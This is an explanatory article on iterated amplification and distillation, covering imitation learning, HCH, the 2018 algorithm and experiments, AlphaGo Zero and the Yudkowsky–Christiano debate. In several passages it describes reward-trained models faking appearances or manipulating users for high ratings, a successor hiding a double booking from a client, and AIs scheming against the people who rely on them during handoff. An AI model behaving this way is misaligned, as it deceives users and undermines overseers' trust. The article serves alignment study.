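# Amplifying and distilling human imitators: can AI systems become superhuman while still imitating human judgement?

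## What imitation of humans offers, and why amplification is added to it

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems that can do more than any person while still making decisions as people would. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed it in posts and papers between 2016 and 2018. The method begins with a model that imitates a person. The person then works on problems with many copies of that model, and developers train a new model to imitate the whole group. The cycle then repeats with the new model.

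The proposal responds to a limit of imitation. A model that copies people well learns their restraint along with their skills, but it has no obvious way to surpass those skills. Training a model to surpass them usually means rewarding results, so its behaviour depends on what its developers chose to measure.

### Imitation learning and reward training

Imitation learning trains a model to predict and reproduce what a demonstrator does. The training data are pairs: a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the demonstrator took in it. The model is a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each situation. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, training looks for the policy that gives the highest average log-probability to the demonstrator's actual choices:

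$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations. The robotics paper *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) equivalently describes this policy as the one that minimises the expected KL divergence between demonstrator and model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

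Suppose an assistant who arranges lunches for a client books the café four times in five and the restaurant otherwise. The formula gives its best score to a model that assigns the café a probability of 0.8. A model that always booked the café would score worse, even if the client always preferred the café, because the formula doesn't include what happens after the booking. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) makes this explicit by removing the reward from the mathematical description of the task before defining imitation. The first stage of training a language model has the same form, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action. A human imitator is a model that has learned human behaviour in this way and stands in for a person.

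Reward training, usually called reinforcement learning, changes a model so that its outputs score higher on some measure of success or approval. The model tries different outputs, and those that score well become more likely, whether or not any person would have produced them. Most systems in use combine imitation with reward training. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all the leading language models as reward-trained agents that are penalized for departing from a purely predictive base model, in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*.

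Reward training can discover strategies that no demonstrator knew, which makes it both attractive and worrying. Developers can rarely write down what they want, so they reward something measurable that usually correlates with it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model that optimises hard enough for reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

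Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of Christiano's scheme, places training methods on a spectrum from broad to narrow. Broad methods score a system on the eventual consequences of its actions, or train it to infer a person's deepest long-term values and act on them. Narrow methods train it to copy an expert, to infer only the expert's near-term aims, or to make individual choices that a person rates as reasonable. Narrow training keeps a system within the range of known human behaviour, which reduces the risk that it pursues ends its users do not share but severely limits what it can do. Imitation generally lies at the narrowest, lowest-risk end of the spectrum.

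### Why imitation may be safer, and where it stops

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call doing what a trusted human would have done after some time to think a plausible goal for a powerful system to optimise safely, because if the system gets it right, the outcome is no worse than if that human had held the system's capabilities. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, go further and argue that an imitator that seized control of humanity would be a very bad imitation of any human.

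All of this depends on the copy being faithful. A behavioural clone learns only from the situations in its demonstrations. *Learning from Observation* warns that in other situations it may make up actions and drift away from the expert. Taylor and colleagues point out that a badly formalised imitation target could favour performing brain surgery on the trusted human to find out more exactly what they would have done. Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, sees the boundary between the person and the world as the biggest obstacle to a later imitation-based plan. The model's inputs have to contain everything the person is reacting to, or the model must learn to predict the outside world as well as the person.

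The formula limits the imitator's capability because it doesn't reward outperforming the demonstrator. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that this is a common point of confusion in the field. An imitator is in general not meant to outperform its expert, they explain, though there are exceptions where extra mechanisms correct or refine what a poor expert did. They also list advantages that don't depend on surpassing the expert: the imitator runs fast and cheaply, can make decisions without anyone present, and can handle far larger problems than the expert could when the expert is a slow algorithm.

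The main advantages of a human imitator are speed and number. An AI that imitates one competent person could be run as ten thousand copies, each working many times faster than the original. That may be enough for much of what people want from advanced AI. It does not obviously help with tasks that no single person can perform or even judge, since there are no demonstrations of them to copy. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy, the scientific frontier and the security of a large computer network as examples.

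Reaching human level by imitation may itself be hard. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues doubted that the method would scale to imitating, say, an engineer designing a new type of jet engine. The system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

### The handoff problem

Suppose developers build good human imitators, but the imitators aren't capable enough, perhaps because rivals have trained stronger systems on reward. The developers, or the imitators working for them, must then switch to more capable systems trained in another way. This is the handoff problem. The argument for trusting an imitator was that it was trained to imitate ordinary human behaviour, so that argument doesn't apply to a successor trained for something else. The imitators may have done a lot of useful research by then, but the switch is still the hard step.

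Developers try to soften the switch by penalising the successor for straying from the imitator. They subtract a multiple of the KL divergence between the two from the successor's reward. Cohen and colleagues show that when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person's behaviour, this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent. The penalty can be weak because it depends on how unlikely an action is under the imitator, not on whether the action is acceptable. If the imitator gives an action a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that takes it with certainty incurs a divergence of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, and a large enough reward will outweigh the resulting penalty.

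The problem also arises for AI systems that are not imitators. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers the general case, in which people leave AIs to do virtually all the work of building more capable and aligned successors. It proposes handing over when the AIs are only a little above the minimum capability that the work requires. It also requires that, at that point, the AIs are not scheming against the people who rely on them, and that they are aligned enough and effective enough at the key tasks.

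Iterated amplification is meant to avoid the abrupt switch to a different kind of system by taking many small steps instead of one large one. At each step, the new model is still trained to do what people would do with help.

### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Cotra explains the scheme with the example of a personal assistant. A human assistant, H, trains a first model, A[0], by a narrow method such as imitation. The model reads instructions, writes emails and makes schedules as H would. It has no abilities that H lacks, but it is quick and can be copied many times. When H takes on a job for a client, H delegates parts of it to copies of A[0]. One copy finds the best time for the client's recurring team meetings, another chooses what to order for lunch, and a third balances the client's personal budget. H combines their results into better decisions than H could have made alone in the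 same time.

Amplification makes a more capable overseer by letting a person, H, put subquestions to many copies of the current model, A[0]. Cotra writes the combined system as Amplify(H, A[0]). It makes better decisions than A[0] does, but it is slower and takes more computation because every request involves H and many copies of the model. The next step is distillation, which trains one fast model to reproduce the output of a slower or larger system. The resulting model, A[1], directly gives the answers the combined system would have given. One round of amplification followed by distillation is called a generation, as is the model it produces. H then delegates to copies of A[1], the new combined system is used to train A[2], and so on.

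Elsewhere in machine learning, distillation has a narrower meaning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use it only for training a student network to match the full probabilities of a teacher network. They contrast it with imitation, where the learner is given only the action the expert chose. Writers on amplification use the term for both kinds of copying, and sometimes for training on the overseer's scores.

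A reader's comment under Cotra's post shows how fast the imitated group grows. If A[0] is useless and each office consists of one human and two copies of the latest model, then A[1] imitates one person, A[2] imitates three and A[3] imitates seven. In general, A[n] imitates $2^n - 1$ people, which is 1,023 after ten generations and over a million after twenty. Each generation involves only one real person and two copies of a model, and the rest of the group exists only in what earlier models have learned.

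The ideal limit of this growth is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. The assistant's copy who handles the budget could pass the tax question to a copy of her own, who could pass on part of it. Nobody can run HCH, but it defines what a perfect version of the loop would imitate.

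Cotra's example assumes a starting model, A[0], of nearly human ability, produced by a much more powerful form of imitation learning than existed in 2018. Readers objected to this assumption, saying that Christiano had agreed in discussion that it was misleading. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested on small algorithmic problems, the model starts by answering at random.

### How the idea developed

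By January 2016, Christiano had described HCH as a way to state precisely what a person's considered judgement would be. He already saw a tension in it, because a more guarded person would make the system less capable. That October, he posed amplification as a separate problem, which was to build a better policy from many calls to a weak one, given plenty of time and computing power.

The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero supplied a working precedent a year later. Its network proposes moves, a search that calls the network many times finds better moves, and the network then learns to predict the outcome of the search. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) hoped to carry over to other domains the loop's repeated use of a procedure that improves a policy. If such a procedure also preserved alignment, repeating it might produce systems that are both powerful and aligned.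 His candidate was "think longer". The analogy is loose in one important respect, because a game of Go ends with a winner, which corrects the program however badly both sides have played, while a question about economic policy has no such ending. A commenter under the post raised this difference, and the reply granted that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense better grounded and more likely to be stable.

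In October 2018, OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) announced the first experiments and warned that the idea was "in its very early stages". A week later, Christiano (2018) began collecting the argument in a sequence of posts, *Iterated Amplification*. In a later remark, included in the LessWrong reader question *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, Christiano said that the algorithm is "still not really fleshed out" and is better described as a research direction.

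### Anchoring, and two separate questions

A successor is anchored if its outputs are still what the imitated people, working together as set up, would have produced. For example, A[1] is anchored if, when the client asks for a plan for the week, it gives the plan that H and the copies of A[0] would have given. An anchored successor can still be wrong or bad. If H is careless with money, the successor may well be too. Anchoring is also hard to check after many generations, because nobody can assemble a million assistants and compare their answer with the model's.

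The loop can raise capability from one generation to the next without keeping the anchor, or the reverse. If H's office plans no better than H alone, a perfect copy of the office is anchored, but the loop has gained nothing. If developers train A[1] on the client's satisfaction ratings, it may soon earn better ratings than the office ever did, partly by learning not to mention a double booking that H would have reported.

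Cotra considers three conditions necessary for the scheme, though probably not sufficient. First, distillation must produce a model that behaves as its overseer would have, without losing anything important that the overseer values. Second, amplification must not introduce harmful aims when it combines many well-behaved copies. Third, there must be a threshold of general ability above which a person with unlimited time and memory, and assistants of similar intelligence, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, and at least some human experts must be above it.

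## The training loop, step by step

Christiano and colleagues wrote the first working version of the loop in 2018, as an algorithm for training a model to answer questions. It differs from the assistant example in two practical ways. It keeps improving a single model instead of producing successors A[0], A[1], A[2], and it uses a second model to do most of the person's work.

### The 2018 algorithm

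The algorithm involves one person and two models:

- H is the human expert, who can split a question into subquestions and settle on an answer once the subanswers are in.
- X is the model in training. It answers questions directly, and at first its answers are random.
- H′ is a model that learns to predict H's decisions. It stands in for H when the program needs more training data than a person could help to produce.

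When H answers a question $Q$ with help from X, the program records the exchange as a transcript:

$$\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_k, A_k, A)$$

H reads $Q$ and asks a subquestion $Q_1$, and X returns $A_1$. H then asks $Q_2$, which may depend on $A_1$, and continues until X has answered $k$ subquestions, where $k$ is fixed in advance. Finally, H gives the answer $A$. The transcript contains $k+1$ decisions by H, which are the $k$ subquestions and the final answer.

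Four processes run at the same time. In the pseudocode below, D is the collection of questions from which the program draws.

```
start: X and H' are untrained

repeat all four in parallel:

  1. COLLECT    draw Q from D
                for i = 1 to k:  H poses Q_i,  X returns A_i
                H gives the answer A
                store the transcript (Q, Q_1, A_1, ..., Q_k, A_k, A)

  2. IMITATE H  train H' on stored transcripts
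                to predict each Q_i and the final A

  3. AMPLIFY    draw Q from D
                for i = 1 to k:  H' poses Q_i,  X returns A_i
                H' gives the answer A
                store the pair (Q, A)

  4. DISTIL     train X on stored pairs to predict A from Q
```

Only the first process takes up H's time. The second is ordinary imitation learning, with H as the demonstrator. The third is amplification with H′ in H's place, and the fourth is distillation. The pairs used to train X leave out the subquestions, so X learns the answers but not the steps behind them.

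X therefore imitates the person, H, only indirectly, by copying the combined system of H′ and X, in which H′ copies H. If H′ has a habit that H lacks, the habit enters X's training data without any person seeing it. H′ also has to keep learning as long as X does. In early transcripts, H gets nonsense from X and must manage alone, while in later ones H gets good answers and builds on them. An H′ trained only on early transcripts would not have learned how H uses a good answer.

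*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this general design imitative amplification. It defines the method as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a human who answers questions with access to M. It adds that Amp(M) can sometimes be computed without an actual human. Using H′ is one way to do this.

The algorithm has no clear boundary between generations, because the target changes whenever X does. To keep the target more stable, Christiano and colleagues had the third process use an average of X's parameters over roughly the last thousand training batches instead of the latest parameters.

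### A worked example: the fifth power of a permutation

One of the tasks in the 2018 paper is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation σ sends each number in a list to a number in the same list, and no two numbers to the same place. Here is one on eight numbers:

| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(x)$ | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

$\sigma^5(1)$ is the result of applying σ five times to 1. The table gives 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5, so the answer is 5.

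H does not follow the chain. H can look up one entry of the table at a time, which Christiano and colleagues call a primitive question, and always gets the correct entry. H also knows two rules for halving a power:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

In the first round, X is useless, but H can find squares and cubes by lookups alone. For $\sigma^2(1)$, H looks up $\sigma(1) = 4$ and $\sigma(4) = 7$ and answers 7. For $\sigma^2(7)$, H looks up $\sigma(7) = 2$ and $\sigma(2) = 8$ and answers 8. X trains on many such answers until it can give squares and cubes directly.

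In the second round H can find the fifth power. The rule for odd powers, with $k = 2$, turns it into $\sigma(\sigma^2(\sigma^2(1)))$:

1. H asks X for $\sigma^2(1)$, and X returns 7.
2. H asks X for $\sigma^2(7)$, and X returns 8.
3. H looks up $\sigma(8)$ in the table, gets 5, and answers 5.

X then trains on the pair "$\sigma^5(1)$, 5", along with other fourth to seventh powers. In the third round, H can get $\sigma^{10}(1)$ by asking X for a fifth power twice. The reach of the method doubles each time:

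| Round | Powers X learns | What H uses to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | lookups only |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | X's answers for powers 2 and 3, and a lookup for odd powers |
| 3 | 8 to 15 | X's answers for powers 4 to 7, and a lookup for odd powers |
| 4 | 16 to 31 | X's answers for powers 8 to 15, and a lookup for odd powers |
| 5 | 32 to 63 | X's answers for powers 16 to 31, and a lookup for odd powers |

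After $r$ rounds, X can handle every power below $2^{r+1}$. H never needs to ask more than three questions, even for the 63rd power. Without distillation, H would have to keep breaking questions down until the table could answer every part, and the 63rd power would take 63 lookups.

The actual program draws questions about all powers from the start, instead of finishing one round before starting the next. Questions about high powers get wrong answers until X has learned the low powers. Those wrong answers enter X's training data, but the program discards each question-answer pair after using it about ten times, so better answers soon replace them.

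H cannot notice mistakes in this task. If X wrongly returned 3 for $\sigma^2(7)$, H would look up $\sigma(3)$ and answer 6, and X would learn that answer. Christiano and colleagues measured a small loss of accuracy of this kind. X was always less accurate than the combined system it was copying. The combined system was slightly less accurate on one band of powers than X was on the band below, because it needed several correct answers from X at once.

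### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that served as a precedent for the scheme, trains in a similar loop. Its network looks at a board position and produces $p$, a probability for each move, and $v$, an estimate of who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network. This Monte Carlo tree search produces a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$, which is usually much stronger than $p$. The search does the work of amplification. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then adjust the network to minimise this loss:

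$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The middle term is distillation, and it has the same form as behavioural cloning, with the search as the demonstrator. The last term only keeps the network's parameters, $\theta$, from growing too large. In the first term, $z$ is 1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost, as determined by the rules of Go.

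The 2018 algorithm has no equivalent of $z$. In the same notation, the loss for X is $-\log X(A \mid Q)$, where $A$ is the combined system's answer. X therefore lowers its loss by reproducing that answer even when it is wrong.

Expert iteration is the more general method behind such programs. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), tree search plans moves, a neural network generalises from the plans, and the network then guides the next search. Christiano and colleagues say that their loop differs mainly in having no external objective. Expert iteration's search optimises a given goal, whereas in iterated amplification the goal is only implicit in how H splits questions and combines the answers. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification has to build one from nothing.

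AlphaGo Zero is some of the strongest evidence that such a loop can raise capability. It started from random play and, after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But its distillation was far from complete. After a longer run of 40 days with a larger network, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network playing without search had a rating of 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four, so a developer who deployed only the distilled network would have had a much weaker player.

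AlphaGo Zero offers little support for the idea that a loop of this kind stays close to human judgement. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. They suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play. Nothing pushed it towards human-like play, since it used no human games and was trained only to win. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) points out that people often measure a Go program's success on a single axis, without distinguishing alignment from capability. A personal assistant can be skilful and still work against the client, but success at Go doesn't test for this.

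AlphaGo Zero's training loop is better grounded than amplification's because the result of each game corrects it. In the comments under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano wrote that this difference was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments, which tested whether the amplification loop could be stable without game results to correct it.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran the algorithm on five toy problems. In each, X receives data, such as a permutation or a network of linked points, and answers questions about it. A short hand-written program replaced the human H.

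| Task | Typical question | How the coded H breaks it up | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | What is $\sigma^k(x)$? | Halve the power | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition and evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of $f$ over all strings matching `0**1**`? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
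| Union find | What is the label of the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$? | Find the first step of the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The shortest-path task shows that the loop can also work by improving a guess. To find the first step from $x$ to $y$, the coded H asks X the same question and gets a candidate. H gets a second candidate by either asking X again or picking a random neighbour of $x$. If both are real neighbours, H asks for their distances to $y$ and keeps the closer one. At first X's suggestions are useless, so the good candidates come from the random neighbours, but X learns from the candidates H keeps and its suggestions improve.

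Training began with problems of size 8 and moved to slightly larger ones, up to size 64, whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks nearly as well, with at worst a modest slowdown, although the primitive lookups were the only correct answers X received from outside the loop.

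The loop mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. It made between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, while direct training took tens of millions of labelled examples. H′ needed little data because learning to halve a power is much easier than learning to compute one. The loop did not reduce computation, because X still trained on a very large number of examples, and H′ and X had to produce them first. Answering one question this way took between three and ten calls to each model, which roughly doubled the total computation per question.

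Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications in their experiments. First, the coded H already had a way to break up every question, so the experiments did not test whether people can do this for real tasks. Second, the correct answers could be computed, which made progress easy to measure, but the method is meant for tasks where they cannot. Third, X learned by copying answers, whereas in many important applications the researchers expected to learn a reward function from the combined system and train X to maximise it. Fourth, the collection of questions, D, already covered every subquestion that H would ask, but in a realistic application the designers would have to construct such a collection themselves.

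Because the coded H follows correct rules, a huge team of Hs would give the correct answer, so one accuracy figure measures both whether the model is right and whether it agrees with the team. With a person in H's place, the team's answer and the correct answer could differ, and a model might become more accurate than the team by departing from its judgement.

The original code came with a warning that it was not meant for reproducing the results. Working with the researcher William Saunders, the programmer rmoehn adapted it to run on ordinary computers in a version called *amplification*. A tiny model reaches nearly 100% accuracy on small permutation problems after about 4,000 training steps, which take around 25 minutes without a graphics processor.

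### The inductive argument

The case for trusting the loop resembles a mathematical proof by induction, which shows that something holds at the first step and that each step passes it on to the next. It has three premises:

1. The first imitator is acceptable.
2. If a model is acceptable, then H working with copies of that model is acceptable too.
3. If H working with copies of a model is acceptable, then the next model, distilled from that combined system, is acceptable.

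If all three are true, every later model is acceptable, however many rounds the loop runs. Nobody has to inspect the thousandth model to know this. That is a large part of the argument's appeal, because the thousandth model's work may be too hard for a person to judge.

The first premise is easy to establish for the 2018 algorithm, because X starts out random, H ignores it, and the first competent version of X copies what H does unaided. It is harder to establish if the developer starts from a language model trained on a large part of the internet, because that model has learned from many people besides H.

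How much the second premise assumes depends on what "acceptable" means. If it means anchored, the premise is close to true by construction, provided that H, or a faithful H′, really does the coordinating. When A[1] answers as a group of people would, H with copies of A[1] answers as a larger group would, because H has added those groups to the team. If "acceptable" instead means acting in the client's interests, the premise becomes a claim about how organisations behave, since a group of well-meaning assistants who each see only part of the job could still mislead a client. Proving that a model is anchored is therefore different from proving that it is safe, which requires an argument that the group's own judgement is good.

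The third premise has to hold for every question H will ever ask the new model, including subquestions nobody has thought of yet. This is why the choice of D is so important. Induction also requires the premise to hold exactly, but in the 2018 experiments X was always a little less accurate than its target. A developer can allow for some copying error, but then has to show that the total error stays small over many rounds.

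Capability grows only if H working with several copies of X does at least slightly better than one copy alone at every stage. None of the premises covers this requirement. Christiano and colleagues call it the key assumption of the method, and it depends on whether real tasks can be broken into parts.

### Later runs of the loop

Nobody has run the full loop at scale with human demonstrators. Later projects have either used people but skipped distillation, or done both amplification and distillation without people.

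In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (July 2019), Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller reported that the 2018 paper was still the only implementation, and that no one had published research aimed at natural-language tasks. They described the training data more simply, as a base case of solutions to the easiest problems and a recursive step of human demonstrations showing how to reduce each harder problem to slightly easier ones. They proposed three projects, which they were not working on. One would apply the loop to school mathematics problems written in English, where the best existing model got 76% right on problems like those in its training data and 50% on problems with larger quantities. Another would train networks on the internal steps of ordinary computer programs. The last would let a system choose between the fast distilled model and the slow combined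 one depending on how hard the question was.

Evans and colleagues also explained why distillation might fail even with perfect training data. A person can reduce 384 × 19 to easier products, such as 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and continue down to single digits. But a small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single step, even from correct answers. The full tree of subproblems can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and in general no single call to a model can reproduce it. An approximation is enough for AlphaGo Zero, and Evans and colleagues suggest that other systems could fall back on slow decomposition where the fast distilled model is unreliable.

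The closest attempt with real people is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI project on summarising novels. A fixed program cut each book into pieces. Paid labellers wrote summaries of the pieces, and later of groups of summaries that a model had written. The language model GPT-3 learned from the labellers' summaries, and then from their choices between pairs of its own summaries. It could cover books of hundreds of thousands of words by summarising its own summaries, and the labellers who trained it never had to read a whole book.

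The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of books and 5 out of 7 for over 15%, though on average they were significantly worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries of individual pieces, because mistakes from every level ended up in them. In the 2018 algorithm's terms, Wu and colleagues trained something like H′ on human data and ran the whole tree each time they wanted a summary. They did not train an X to go straight from a book to its summary, which they said would need a model that could take in far more text at once. The larger of their two models did significantly better with reward training than with imitation alone, so their best results are not evidence about pure imitation.

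*Iterated Decomposition* (2023) kept people involved as programmers, who wrote procedures that split a task, such as answering a question about a scientific paper, into many calls to a language model. They used a purpose-built debugging tool to find where a procedure went wrong, then revised it. *Iterated Decomposition* discusses distillation only as future work, as a way to make such procedures more efficient.

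*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) went furthest in running both steps repeatedly with a language model. Its model, which had 582 million parameters, learned to add longer and longer numbers.

The model first learned from a script to do sums of up to six digits, both by answering directly and by removing the last digit from each number to leave a shorter sum. Shortening sums carried over to longer numbers much better than answering directly. The model could therefore use shortening to solve sums one digit longer than it could answer directly, then train on the results until it could answer those directly too.

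Zhang and Parkes had no outside source of correct answers after the six-digit stage, so they relied on consistency. The model shortened each sum by one to five digits, guessed the rest each time, and took a majority vote over the five results. It also solved $b + a$ separately from $a + b$, and the program threw out the sum if the two answers differed. With these checks the loop ran for 22 rounds, from 7 digits to 28, before accumulated errors stopped it at 29. The final model was at least 98% accurate on sums of up to 29 digits and 88% accurate at 30, but got none right at 35 or more. The full loop therefore ran without an external measure of success, on a task where consistency is a good sign that an answer is correct. The demonstrations came from a script, and Zhang and Parkes hoped to remove the need for human demonstrations.

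Work in 2026 has gone further in that direction. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a language model proposes solutions to questions without known answers, checks them with further prompts, and trains on those that pass. STONE, the method Chen, Xiao and colleagues present in *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), is closer to amplification. The model writes easier problems related to a hard one and keeps those on which its own attempts consistently agree. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the worked solutions to these problems with the final answers removed. Another copy, the student, sees only the original problem and learns from the teacher. When the models answered without a long reasoning stage, STONE raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 13.2 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 22.7 points for one with 8 billion. Those gains were 2.5 and 2.7 times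 as large as the gains from giving the teacher the correct solutions. The easier problems serve the same purpose as H's subquestions, but the model writes and selects them itself.

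## What a tree of human imitators can work out

If distillation were perfect, every generation of the loop would answer as a finite version of HCH would. A finite HCH is a tree of people who delegate to assistants, except for those at the bottom, who answer unaided. The loop can produce something more capable than any one person only if such a tree is more capable than any one person.

### The size of the tree and the help it needs

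Suppose everyone who delegates has $b$ assistants and there are $d$ levels below the top. The number of people in the tree is

$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \cdots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

With ten assistants each and six levels, $N$ is 1,111,111. Each generation adds one level, so the loop would reach that size in seven generations. If everyone works for one day, the tree does about 3,000 years of work.

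However, nobody in the tree works on anything for longer than that day. This limit comes from the training data, because developers can record people doing thousands of short tasks but can't collect thousands of ten-year projects. The capability premise is that a group can do better than an individual even when each member does only a small part. Without the time limit, the premise would be almost trivial, since a group can match its best member by giving that member the whole job.

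Christiano and colleagues require only that help from copies of the model improve the answer "at all". If ten copies together do 10% better than one copy alone, their joint answer is still worth training on, however wasteful the teamwork. The copies can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task can't be done in parallel. They should be easier to manage than employees, because training gives them no aim except to solve the problem they are given. Designers could work out an elaborate procedure for cooperation once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to each new employee.

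Their main example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model that imitated human planners would inherit their mistakes, which may be large. A model that learned from how transit systems turn out would wait about ten years for each new result. Amplification would instead split the question up, roughly like this:

```
Which of the two transit designs is better?
|-- Which is more useful?
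|   |-- Which routes and groups of users does each serve well or badly?
|   |-- How many people will use it, and how many can it carry?
|   `-- How often will it be late or out of service?
|-- Which costs less?
|   |-- What did comparable projects cost to build?
|   |-- What will maintenance cost over time?
|   `-- How should costs now count against costs much later?
`-- What could go wrong with each?
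```

Some of these questions are factual, while others, such as how to weigh present costs against ones in the distant future, call for value judgements. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn the values and the skills together. They argue that a copy of the model will compare the designs better if it has the subanswers.

That is plausible when the answer is mostly a sum of separate estimates, but less clear when the parts interact. A timetable that suits the northern suburbs might cause delays at a junction in the centre, and an assistant who has seen only the question about suburbs has no reason to mention the junction. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering them together, but they expect the distilled model to learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

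A small gain in every round doesn't determine how much the loop will improve the system overall. If each round improved some measure of quality by 10%, forty rounds would multiply it by about 45. If the gains started at 10% and halved each round, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

### People who each live for one day

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the alignment paper by Taylor and colleagues, argued that small pieces of work might never add up to a large discovery. He imagined copies of a person who each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a system of such people could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. The method uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly a slope changes, without writing out the full table of them, called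 the Hessian. For a network with a million parameters, that table would have a trillion entries.

Yudkowsky chose this example because he could find no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. A second derivative is easier, because a person can think of it as acceleration. Passing on notes doesn't obviously solve the problem. One person can write a lesson for the next, but each has only a day, so if calculus takes a month to learn, nobody in the tree will ever know it.

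The people could still carry out a calculation that none of them understands. Each could follow fixed rules for reading and writing symbols, so that together they run a computer program. Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. But any inventions would then come from the program, and the people may be unable to judge what it is doing. This also affects whether the tree's conclusions stay acceptable.

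He raised a separate objection about where improvement comes from. Suppose a neural network's Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, run it for another 200 steps, and repeat. If the original network would stop improving after enough steps, this procedure stops improving too. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because it learns from game results, but a loop with no outside measure of success can only move towards what the original system would have concluded anyway.

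Christiano largely accepted this, and agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider that a serious limit, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person had only a short time. On Hessian-free optimisation, he proposed running the experiment. He wouldn't try that exact case, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he expected to manage tasks that looked even harder to him. He first wanted Yudkowsky to predict more precisely what would fail. He thought they disagreed about how far mental work can be divided, and hoped to settle this with simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

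Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but he doubted that people working for a day each could substitute for one, especially if the first imitators were less intelligent than the average person. Christiano expected that they could, but this is a conjecture about human thought. The 2018 experiments couldn't test it because a short program, rather than a person, divided up the questions.

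The details of the example are out of date. An imitator built from a language model can already do calculus, so its copies don't have to rediscover it in a day. Distillation also lets later models keep some of what earlier groups worked out. But the objection still applies to any idea that is new to the starting model and takes longer to grasp than one call allows. Distillation can store such an idea only after some group has found it.

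### Ought's experiments with people

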